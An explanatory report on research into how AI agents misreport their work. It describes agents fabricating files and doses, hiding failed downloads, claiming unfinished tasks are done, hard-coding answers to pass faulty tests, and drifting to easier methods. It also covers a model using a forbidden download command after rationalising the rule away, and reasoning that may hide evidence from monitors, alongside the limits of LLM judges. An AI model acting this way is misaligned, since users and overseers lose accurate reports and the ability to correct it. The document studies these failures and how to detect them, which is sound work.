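The agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers on tasks that both completed, and the OpenHands agents cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person. Those figures leave out the cost of checking for invented data. Freelancers who handed a whole task to an AI tool took 17.7% longer than those who worked without one, partly because they had to check and debug the results. But that slowdown is based on only about three of the 48 freelance recordings, since about a quarter involved AI and a quarter of those used it for the whole task.

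### When the file will not open

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents hide an obstacle. The researchers wrote 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance and law, and made sure the agent could not complete them as requested. The users' requests were ordinary and put no pressure on the agent to lie.

The researchers judge each run twice, once from the agent's final report and once from the full record of its actions. They count a run as "upward deception" if the task appears complete from the report but not from the record. The name comes from studies of employees who hide bad news from their managers, but the definition does not require intent to deceive.

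The table gives results for 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent counted as honest if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer came from.

| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | Gave an answer anyway | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
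| The file lacked the necessary information | Gave a definite answer anyway | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name was not | Answered from the other file | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
| The agent had no download tool | Left out the failed download | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
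| The agent had no download tool | Created a file and passed it off as the download | 22.3% | 5.0% (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The requested file did not exist online | Left out the failed download | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| The requested file did not exist online | Created a file and passed it off as the download | 45.0% | 0% (GPT-5) | 70.0% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

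The first two rows combine guesses with simulated results. In one run, an agent looking for a dose of Xarelto, an anticoagulant, logged "Dose found: None", then chose a specific dose and gave a plausible reason for it. In the worst runs, agents wrote entire documents, such as medical records, saved them under the requested file name, read them back and analysed them as if they were genuine.

GPT-5 often wrote a substitute file too, but it labelled the file as synthetic, which the researchers count as honest, so its scores for created files are low. That rule is reasonable because a labelled substitute works like a stated assumption. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's training against deception. Even so, GPT-5 gave an answer without disclosing the problem in 62.5% of tasks with a broken reading tool and 75.0% of those where the file lacked the necessary information.

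GPT-5 also did the judging, including of its own answers. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

These rates apply only after an obstacle appears, so a firm would also need to know how often its files cause one. If one task in fifty includes a file the agent cannot open, and the agent conceals this 62.5% of the time, then 0.02 × 0.625 = 1.25% of tasks, or one in 80, would contain a concealed failure. Most users would not expect a failure that rare, but it would matter to a firm that handles hundreds of files a week.

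### Telling the agent to report problems

Guo and colleagues tested whether changing the request would get three models that often concealed failures to disclose them. In one experiment, they removed the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice option. In another, they told the agent not to guess or simulate results and to report anything unusual. The table shows how often the agents still failed to disclose the problem.

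| Model | Fixed format required | No fixed format | Original instructions | Told not to guess and to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

The explicit instructions, only a sentence or two long, reduced concealment by 40% to 61% but still left at least a quarter of the failures undisclosed. The effect of the answer format is easier to overlook. An agent that may reply only with a letter from A to D cannot explain that the file would not open. The property lawyer could create the same problem by asking for a table with one row per lease and no other text. A column headed "Could not read" would give the model a place to report the scans.

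Other changes helped less. In the download tasks, the agent usually had to fetch a document and then answer a question about it. Removing the question led all three models to report the failed download more often, though GLM-4.5 only slightly, but none created fewer fake files. Removing hints about the document's contents made little difference.

### Books that should not balance

Accounting checks can encourage models to swap the task, because books that balance look finished even if the entries are wrong. Penrose, an AI company, tested models on accounting in 2025 using a year of records from a real software business. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) reports that the strongest models were within 1% of human accountants' balances at the end of the first month, but that overall balances were later off by more than 15%, or about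 half a million dollars.

According to the article, models sometimes recorded transactions before they fully understood the source data, then gave up trying to correct the mistakes. This is mainly a case of accumulating errors. It would be silent substitution if a model stopped correcting the books and still presented them as properly closed, but it is unclear from the article whether this happened.

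*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invoices, bank statements, contracts and other documents from invented businesses, and asked for journal entries and a balance sheet. Of the 710 bundles, 230 contained a planted contradiction, such as an invoice whose total did not match the tax and other amounts, or an invalid tax exemption certificate. The models were supposed to flag the contradiction, identify its type and leave the balance sheet empty.

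In 1,380 attempts, the six models noticed that something was wrong 1,110 times (80%) and identified the exact type of problem 994 times (72%). A model that returns a finished balance sheet without noticing the contradiction has made an ordinary error, but a model that has evidence of the contradiction and reconciles the books anyway has swapped the task.

An experiment with automatic feedback shows how a checker can encourage a model to swap the task. A program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's own journal entries and compared it with the one the model had reported. If they differed, the program sent a message such as "current assets: submitted $48,500, recalculated $51,300", and the model could revise its answer once. The message compared only the model's own figures and did not give the correct answers. On ordinary bundles, the feedback raised the share of exactly correct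 balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points for the three models tested.

On the 23 bundles with planted contradictions, the same feedback made the models worse at flagging and classifying the problem. Accuracy fell by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash (three bundles), 17 for Qwen 3 235B (four bundles) and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (twelve bundles). The fall for Claude Haiku 4.5 is large enough to take seriously, but the other two could easily be chance, and Tumpati and colleagues treat the fall for Gemini as not statistically significant.

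They suggest that a message about differing totals pushes a model to reconcile the books when it should question the documents. If this applies only to models that missed the contradiction at first, it cannot be the whole explanation, because those answers were already wrong. Presumably some models also withdrew a correct flag or changed its type.

Models in the experiment also reported balance sheets that did not match their own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the correct balance sheet in 47.3% of ordinary bundles, but the sheet it reported was correct in only 6.7%. The cause was probably unreliable addition over many entries, not a deliberate switch to an easier task. An accountant would still be misled, because a balance sheet printed below a list of entries looks like their total.

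### The right documents and the wrong basis

Newer models still change the basis of a calculation partway through. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. Accounting experts wrote the tasks and kept the requests short, without explaining methods that a competent accountant would know. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the marking criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts.

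The team defined types of failure with accounting experts, then had a language model classify 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models. Reasoning errors were the main failure in 59% to 79% of these runs, depending on the model. The models repeatedly found the right documents, often calculated the right intermediate figures, and then used the wrong basis, source or authorisation for the final answer.

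In one case, a charity held $15,000 that a donor had restricted to a particular use. Releasing the money required the donor's written authorisation, but Claude Fable 5 treated a report by the charity's programme director as that authorisation and released the balance. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol had to divide by a fixed number of room-nights, but it left out rooms that were out of order. Muse Spark 1.1 calculated a correct cost allocation, then made it wrong by rescaling the weights.

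These changes could mislead a user just as the invented bills could, since the answer looks like the requested calculation. But the models may simply have got the rules wrong. The categories record only the type of error, not how often a model knew the correct basis and replaced it without saying so.

One example from the benchmark shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has swapped the task. Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of costs paid on clients' behalf with the firm's main accounts, and check whether the firm had treated those costs correctly. Both sets of records had a zero balance, so they agreed. The model reported three mislabelled transactions totalling $2,950 and concluded that the accounts needed no adjustment, pending a review of some records held elsewhere.

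In fact, the firm had recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as its own expenses when it should have recorded them as recoverable from the client. The model had seen the bills but had not opened the document that authorised the firm to recover them. It did the easier part of the job, checking that two totals matched, and took the match as evidence that the fees were recorded correctly. Benchek and colleagues classify the main failure as incomplete information gathering, followed by a reasoning error. The failure would also fit the definition of silent substitution, though the model checked some classifications and mentioned the records it had not seen.

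The scores probably understate how well models would do on everyday bookkeeping, because the team selected companies where three earlier frontier models had done the tasks badly. The models also couldn't ask questions, whereas an accountant who was unsure about the donor's consent would normally ask someone.

### Research plans that shrink

Research projects run for days and contain many steps where an easier method can replace the planned one. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models produce a machine-learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro developed the ideas and plans, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments. Three of the four projects failed, and in all three the agent moved from the specified design to a simpler and more familiar one, which the researchers call implementation drift.

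The clearest case involved a plan to combine two existing techniques by training them together. One was a model that learns to predict how its environment will change, and the other searched through possible sequences of actions to choose the best. When the run had completed only 1% of its training steps and was reaching its time limits, the agent rewrote the training script to use actor-critic, a simpler and common method in which one part of the program chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The agent described the replacement as "vastly more efficient", but the new script no longer tested the planned idea.

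The agent announced the change in its working messages, so anyone reading them could have stopped it. The substitution would become silent if the next stage, or a reader of the finished paper, saw only working code and results. In this project, the failure was discovered at the evaluation stage, where a separate agent checks whether the experiment followed the plan.

A small obstacle could lead the agent to swap the task. In another project, an error in reproducing an existing system led the agent to simplify its work repeatedly without finding the cause. The coding agent also sometimes treated a long training run as a fault and replaced the method. Trehan and Chopra responded by having the agent write, check and run the code as separate tasks, in that order. They did not run a comparison to test this remedy, so its effect is uncertain.

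Agents can also choose an easier kind of research from the beginning. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on new designs for AI models. Its early hypotheses were mostly changes to settings, with few ideas about new mechanisms. They improved after the researchers required it to cite a paper for each hypothesis or declare the hypothesis its own extrapolation. The agent also sometimes ended its turn after submitting a job to the computer cluster. The permissive brief had partly allowed the easy hypotheses, but submitting an experiment is plainly a different task from completing it.

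Someone who has already worked on a research question is best placed to notice when a model has substituted a different one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, including managing computing resources and fixing faults. Their logs showed that they drifted from their instructions and had difficulty abandoning failing approaches and finding creative alternatives when a hypothesis proved false. The design resembles the final check in the Erdős study, where experts compared correct answers with the intended problems, but two projects are too few to estimate how often agents substitute the question.

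Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, ran a larger test of research agents. They asked four agents to reproduce a specific result from each of 100 machine-learning papers, such as 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images. A language model then graded each run from its logs and output files, treating the agent's final report as unverified. It traced every reported number to the program that produced it and checked whether the agent had used the right data, method and scale.

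Under this grading, an agent scores zero if it copies the number from the paper, writes it into the code as a constant, or reports a substitute measurement. Three human graders divided up all the runs that had started and scored them without seeing the model's verdicts, and the two sets of verdicts agreed fairly well. The agents reproduced the result in only 73 of 400 attempts. The other 327 include failures of every kind, so they don't show how often agents substituted another task. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to implement the paper's method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

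### Tests that no honest program can pass

Programmers often define a task with a written description and a set of automatic tests. If an agent can see the tests, they are easier to satisfy than the description. ImpossibleBench exploits this by making the tests contradict the description. *EPISTEME* (2026), a paper on monitoring coding agents, describes ImpossibleBench's two sets of 103 tasks. In one set, a single test expects a wrong value, and in the other, two tests expect different values for the same input.

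Suppose the description asks for a function that adds 20% tax to a price. One test expects an input of 100 to give 120, and another expects an input of 10 to give 13, although the correct result is 12. The agent can respond in several ways:

- It can write the correct function, leave the test failing and report that the test is wrong.
- It can change the test so that it expects 12.
- It can write a function that adds 20%, except when the price is 10, when it returns 13.

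The honest response is to report the faulty test. The special case for 10 meets the literal requirement but makes the program charge the wrong tax, which is specification gaming. If the agent presents the result as a working tax function, that is also silent substitution. Changing the test might be a sensible repair if the agent explains the change, but reporting only that all the tests pass hides the contradiction.

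No program that follows the description can pass every test, so an agent that passes them all must have departed from the task. Researchers can therefore detect cheating without guessing what the user wanted or relying on the agent's account of what it did. However, they cannot use the results to estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary programming work, where an honest solution usually exists.

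Agents may also treat visible tests as the whole task even when an honest solution is available. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues discuss, agents rebuild entire programs and can compare their version with a working original at any time. In 97.4% of runs, agents submitted their work before using half of their token budget, and they tended to submit once the visible tests passed. They could have used the remaining budget to compare many more cases with the original, although some may have stopped early because their program was already complete.

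### Who found the substitutions

In each field, the people who found the problem had something an ordinary user lacks, such as a recording of the agent's actions, knowledge of a planted fault, or the original plan. The table separates measured rates from individual cases.

| Field | Substitution | Who detected it, and how | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Invented figures for unreadable bills, and web copies of company reports that the user had supplied | Wang and colleagues, from recordings of the agents' actions | Anecdotes, though well documented |
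| Blocked file tasks | A guess, another file or a fabricated download | GPT-5 as judge, checking replies against obstacles that Guo and colleagues had created | Measured rates for 11 models on 200 artificial tasks; the models are now old |
| Accounting with contradictory records | A reconciled balance sheet where the model should have flagged a contradiction | Tumpati and colleagues, from contradictions they had planted | Measured, but the effect of feedback comes from 23 bundles per model |
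| Bookkeeping | The wrong basis, source or authorisation | Benchek and colleagues, using expert marking criteria and a language model | A recurring pattern in 74 low-scoring runs, with no separate rate for silent substitution |
| AI research | A simpler method than the planned one | Trehan and Chopra, from the project's logs and code | Anecdotes from four projects, three of which drifted |
| Software | Code that fits a faulty test but breaks the written description | The design of ImpossibleBench, because an honest program cannot pass | Reliable detection, but on contrived tasks that give no rate for ordinary work |

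## How often is unfinished work reported as done?

False success, the claim that unfinished work is done, takes away the user's reason to check. Suppose the property lawyer asks an agent to save its table of break clauses in the client's folder and email a link to the client's surveyor. The email fails to send, but the agent replies that it has done both. The lawyer could have sent the link herself if she had known, but instead the surveyor waits for a link that never arrives.

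### Comparing the claim with the record

Researchers can measure false success by comparing the agent's claim with the result of a final-state check. Advani did this on two benchmarks. In one of them, tau2-bench, an agent deals with simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. Advani collected 9,876 published runs by eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that 1,730 had failed.

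Advani determined what the agent had told the customer in each failed run by searching its last message for set phrases. He or she counted wording such as "successfully" or "all set" as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of wording, or neither, were classed as ambiguous. Manual labels for 200 of the runs matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

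AppWorld tests agents on personal tasks in apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. A run counts as a false success if the agent wrote "success" but automatic tests show that the task failed.

| Setting | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
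| Airline (tau2-bench) | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop (tau2-bench) | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone company (tau2-bench) | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

The 75.8% AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and covers only failures in which the agent gave an explicit verdict on its own work. It leaves out two agent designs that write "success" whenever they finish, and 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without reporting success or failure. Counting those 3,120 runs as failures would lower the percentage, because the agents had not claimed success.

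The telephone company's rate may be low because its simulated customer can check the service independently, whereas at the airline and the shop only the agent can change the records. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has only one setting of this kind and it produced 15 false successes.

### How often would a user meet one?

These percentages are shares of failed runs. Among all runs in the airline and shop settings, about 600 of 5,826, or roughly one in ten, were false successes. Across all three tau2-bench settings, the share was about 6%.

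On AppWorld, false successes accounted for 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. Agents that falsely claimed success on easy tasks made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so many seem to have stopped too early.

The finding means that an agent is less likely to report a failure on an easy task than on a hard one. Users are not necessarily more likely to receive a false report on an easy task, though, because agents usually fail fewer of them. For example, if an agent failed 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, AppWorld's shares would mean that it falsely reported success on about 9% of all easy tasks and 35% of all hard ones.

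On tau2-bench, false successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% for the two Claude models and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, the share ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. These figures come from two benchmarks and different generations of models, so the overall range of 13% to 89% cannot be used to rank the models. Qwen3-Max-Thinking made false claims despite long passages of reasoning, which it used to argue that the requested action should have worked instead of checking the database.

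### Why a second model misses false success

Companies often monitor agents by having another language model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent finished. Advani tested five judge models with five sets of instructions and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect judgement scores 100%.

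The best result on tau2-bench was 64%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it could not see the agent's closing message. The result was 63% when Sonnet was given the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent did not have.

The judges relied on confident wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs in which the agent claimed to have finished 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed than runs in which it admitted failure, regardless of the outcome. When Advani compared false claims of success with honest admissions of failure, the judges rated the false claim as more suspicious only 18% to 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A company that used such a judge to score its agents would give lower scores to those that admit they could not finish.

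Advani also reports that judges reached only 54% on AppWorld. This is weaker evidence because the test compared false successes only with honest failures. Neither kind of run completed its task, so a judge that detected completion perfectly would give both the same answer and score about 50%.

### What simple classifiers detect

Advani had more success with small programs that learn from labelled examples which words and pairs of words in a run tend to accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks outside the training examples, the programs scored about 83% to 85% on the same measure, and a much larger neural network did no better.

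Reviewers who read the 10% of runs that one such classifier ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes. Suppose 1,000 apparently completed jobs include 70 false successes, close to the proportion in the test. The reviewers would read 100 jobs, find about 50 false successes and miss about 20. The other 50 or so jobs they read would be fine.

Advani says that the best judge found 13% of false successes when the same share of runs, 10%, was flagged for review, but this comparison exaggerates the classifier's lead. The judges' test included about 95 false successes and 105 real ones. Flagging 10% of those 200 runs would find at most 20 of the 95 false successes, or 21%, even if every flag were correct. AUROC is a fairer comparison because it does not depend on this mix, and the classifier is still well ahead on it, with 83% against 64%.

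However, this method does not transfer well to other work. A classifier trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, scored only 66% to 70%. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised a simple classifier's score to between 79% and 83%. The property lawyer's firm would therefore have to check a few hundred of its own agents' jobs by hand before using the method. A change of tone can also mislead the classifiers and judges, which changed their verdicts in about 20% to 25% of cases when Advani rewrote honest admissions in a confident style.

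The classifier's 95% result on AppWorld looks stronger but is probably less useful. All the runs in that data had failed, so the classifier seems to predict whether the agent wrote "success" or "fail", which an operator can read directly. Advani recommends using classifiers to select runs for human review, and checking the system's records directly when more is at stake.

### When someone else will finish the job

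Software also relies on agents' reports to decide whether a run should continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examined 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 normally let the model's output determine when a run stops. It also examined the code of OpenHands, a coding agent that marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and does not call a tool. An agent that sends such a reply halfway through a job therefore gets the same status as one that has completed it.

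Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in scheduling and customer support to test how agents report progress at particular stages of a task. In one, a user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The agent moves the meeting, and its next reply must include a tag showing how far the task has got. The correct tag means that something has changed but work remains.

Nine deployed models wrongly reported the task as completed in 6.2% of responses at this stage. The researchers then removed the tool needed for the remaining step and told the models that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose to 64.4%, although no more work had been done. The rate rose for all nine models, by 9 to 88 percentage points.

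Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might use "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do itself. People sometimes use "done" this way, for example after leaving a letter with the post room. The instructions defined the tag as meaning that the whole task was finished, so the reports were wrong by that standard, but they do not prove that the models had lost track of the unfinished step. In either case, if the lawyer's agent passes her email to the firm's mail system and reports "completed", she still doesn't know whether the surveyor received it.

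The experiment made two changes at once, so the researchers tested each one separately in a follow-up with eight models. Removing the tool and assigning the step to another system each tended to increase false completion. Removing the tool also made correct reports more common, or at least no less common, because the models reported their progress more often.

### Reports from newer models

Wang and colleagues also added progress tags to the telephone company tasks in tau2-bench and compared each tag with the state of the system. For four generations of OpenAI models, these were the shares of correct reports:

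| Model | While work was under way | After the task was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |

The figures for the last two models ignore extra formatting around their replies that would have stopped the original scoring program from reading many of their tags. All of GPT-6 Astra's tags would have failed a strict check, so software that expected an exact format could not have used them.

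Most mid-task errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst at this stage, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags were for an earlier stage, before the agent had changed anything, and only 10% to 18% marked the task as complete.

When the work was complete, all of GPT-6 Astra's wrong tags understated its progress. It never reported completion in the 18 cases where it had correctly handed the problem to a human, or in 42 others where the customer had not yet confirmed the fix. This caution is understandable because a customer's service can fail in ways the agent cannot see. For the lawyer, an unnecessary check is less trouble than finding out next month that the surveyor has no link.

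This is limited evidence that newer models avoid false success. The telephone company tasks already had the lowest false success rate in Advani's results, and Wang and colleagues warn that their comparison does not isolate the effect of using a newer model.

### Changing how agents report

Changing the instructions often did little to improve progress reports in the scripted tasks. Wang and colleagues found that reports made at the end of a task were usually much more reliable than reports made during it.

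| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remind the model to add the tag just before it replies | At the stages where the model could act, missing reports fell from 25.4% to 16.6% of cases, but it still called a tool instead of reporting in about half |
| Tell the model the true stage | For the six models with a clear gap between mid-task and final reports, closed at most about a sixth of it |
| Turn on extended reasoning | Changed mid-task accuracy by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, against gaps of 52 to 88 points |
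| Ask for the stage in a separate request | Gave the correct stage in 98.1% of 2,654 requests, all from tasks still awaiting information |
| Ask again after a false report of completion | Corrected none of 820 reports |

Asking directly can therefore get the model to report something it left out, but asking again did not correct a false report. If the lawyer asks "Are you sure you sent it?", another "yes" is little extra evidence, so she needs to see the message in the sent folder.

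When models had to include a tag only in the final reply, they complied 99.0% of the time. But that rule applies only when the task is finished, and at that point models complied almost as often with the rules requiring regular status reports. A tag in the final reply does not help someone who needs to know what remains while the agent is working.

The reminder concerned only the tag, whereas Guo and colleagues' instruction to report problems specified what the agent should disclose when it met an obstacle. That instruction did reduce concealment, but neither change made the reports reliable enough to use without checking.

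Software can use its own records to determine whether a job is finished, rather than relying on the model's progress tags. Wang and colleagues tested this with eight models on the same 12 scenarios. When a session depended on the tags, the agents completed 40.8% of tasks. Premature claims of completion ended 1.6% of sessions, while missing tags ended 22.7%.

When the software checked the records and told the agent to continue, but did not permit it to fill in missing details, agents also completed 40.8% of sessions. Most of the unfinished sessions stalled. The completion rate rose to 81.1% when the message told agents to proceed with the information they had and use defaults for the rest. The record check prevents the software from accepting a false "completed", but the agent still needs an answer or permission to make an assumption to finish.

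### What developers publish about their own models

Developers test how honestly a model reports its work before they release it, and they publish some of the results in system cards, documents that describe the model's abilities and risks. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide which results to publish.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports a substantial improvement in disclosing bad or lazy behaviour. In a separate test, the model used existing code to analyse datasets. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code handled the data badly. Opus 5 flagged the problem in every case, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. The errors were obvious, so the test shows that these models report flaws they can easily see, but it can no longer distinguish between the models.

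The card also reports that Anthropic used models to summarise about 1.5 million training episodes and found that Opus 5 sometimes claimed to have done reasoning or checks that did not appear in its working. Given a puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube, it wrote privately that it would "go with B" because it could not see the pattern clearly. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as though it had worked through the folds.

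In an accounting question, the model calculated working capital of $3,300, which was not one of the choices. It picked $3,600 and left out the detail that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic found that fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored were at least this misleading about the calculation behind the answer. This rate cannot be compared with Advani's percentages because it covers all monitored responses, many of which may have involved no difficulty, while Advani's cover only failures.

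Before release, outside testers said the model sometimes investigated too little or did not complete all of its instructions. Testers inside and outside the company also reported overconfident claims, some based on invented data, which the model later withdrew. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the card with internal records. The review found that the draft was broadly honest, but that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them, and did not discuss Opus 5's tendency to pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. Anthropic revised the draft and says it plans to develop better measures of overconfidence.

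Developers' written standards matter most when a model cannot do what the user asked. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution and tests how closely the model's behaviour matches it. The card also quotes a rule for one web tool, which says the model should tell the user and offer alternatives if it cannot retrieve a page. In at least one case, a late version of Opus 5 instead used a download command that its instructions prohibited. It considered the rule in its reasoning but rationalised that the prohibition did not apply, then answered the user without telling them what had happened.

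The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early copy of Opus 5 and found discrepancies between its reasoning and its output in 1.6% of cases, compared with 15.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.4% for Opus 4.8. This evidence comes from outside the company, but the test concerned attempts to undermine AI safety research, and the institute warns that the model could often distinguish the tests from real use.

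OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding-agent tasks. The headline figure combines false reports with other misconduct, such as exceeding the agent's authority, so it doesn't show how often unfinished work was reported as done.

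OpenAI also says Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have raised fewer flags partly because it saw less evidence of misbehaviour. Six days after publication, the company added a warning to the card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

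## Why do models do this?

A table that covers only thirty-one of forty leases could have several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Five explanations are plausible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| In training and testing, an answer earns more than an admission | The model answers even when it is probably wrong |
| Training rewarded something easier to check than the task itself | Failures are most common where the check is weak or missing |
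| The model reads an unusual request as a common one that it resembles | It gives the usual answer to the unusual request, whether or not anyone checks |
| The model gives up on long or difficult work | It stops earlier as the amount of work grows |
| The model honestly misunderstands what the user wants | A clearer request helps, but a warning about checks makes little difference |

### An answer earns more than an admission

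*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students in an exam where a blank answer earns nothing, so a guess can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives some, but may still score it below a passable answer that contains invented facts. Such scoring also gives no credit for a clarifying question. Most test tasks, like GDPval's, include all the information needed, so they give a model little practice in noticing when something is missing.

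A short calculation shows why guessing pays. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right and *L* the penalty for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is above zero only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

Ordinary accuracy scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it is worth answering whenever the model has any chance of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and not answering scores 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

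Suppose a test asks for 100 break dates. The model has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 20% chance on the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets on average 57 + 8 = 65 right and 35 wrong. If it answers only the 60, it gets on average 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Chance of being right needed to justify an answer | Score if it answers all 100 | Score if it answers only the 60 |
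|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 65 | 57 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 30 | 54 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −40 | 48 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −250 | 30 |

A developer who compares the two approaches on accuracy will prefer the one that guesses, although it gives nearly twelve times as many wrong dates. The lawyer would almost certainly prefer the other, because she can look up a missing date but may not notice a wrong one.

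*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

When four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, were told how the test would treat wrong answers, they declined to answer more often as the stakes rose. But at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would have scored better by answering nothing.

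Smaller models responded much less to the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. The prompt told them to answer only if they were more than 75% likely to be right. Adding a line that permitted only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

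Moon then told the models how likely a proposed answer was to be right and asked whether to give it, so they did not have to estimate this themselves. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, they averaged 0.037. These models therefore had trouble both applying the rule and judging their own chances. Training one of them on stated thresholds did not make it follow new thresholds consistently. Even a model that can apply the rule needs a good estimate of its own accuracy, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive but not that knowledge.

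The evidence that scoring causes models to guess is mostly indirect. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing raises a model's expected score under accuracy scoring, and they argue that developers optimise for such scores throughout development. They do not measure how much guessing would remain if developers stopped optimising for them. Developers can also release a model that declines to answer more often despite the incentive, as happened with GPT-5-mini.

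Another cause of invented facts begins in pretraining, when models learn to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The break date in a private lease is like a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data, so a model that cannot read the lease can only guess a plausible date.

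Researchers disagree about whether developers can ever eliminate such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid them on every possible input, which would mean developers can only manage and disclose them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could avoid inventing anything by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing sums on a calculator and otherwise saying "I don't know". Such a program would be nearly useless to a lawyer.

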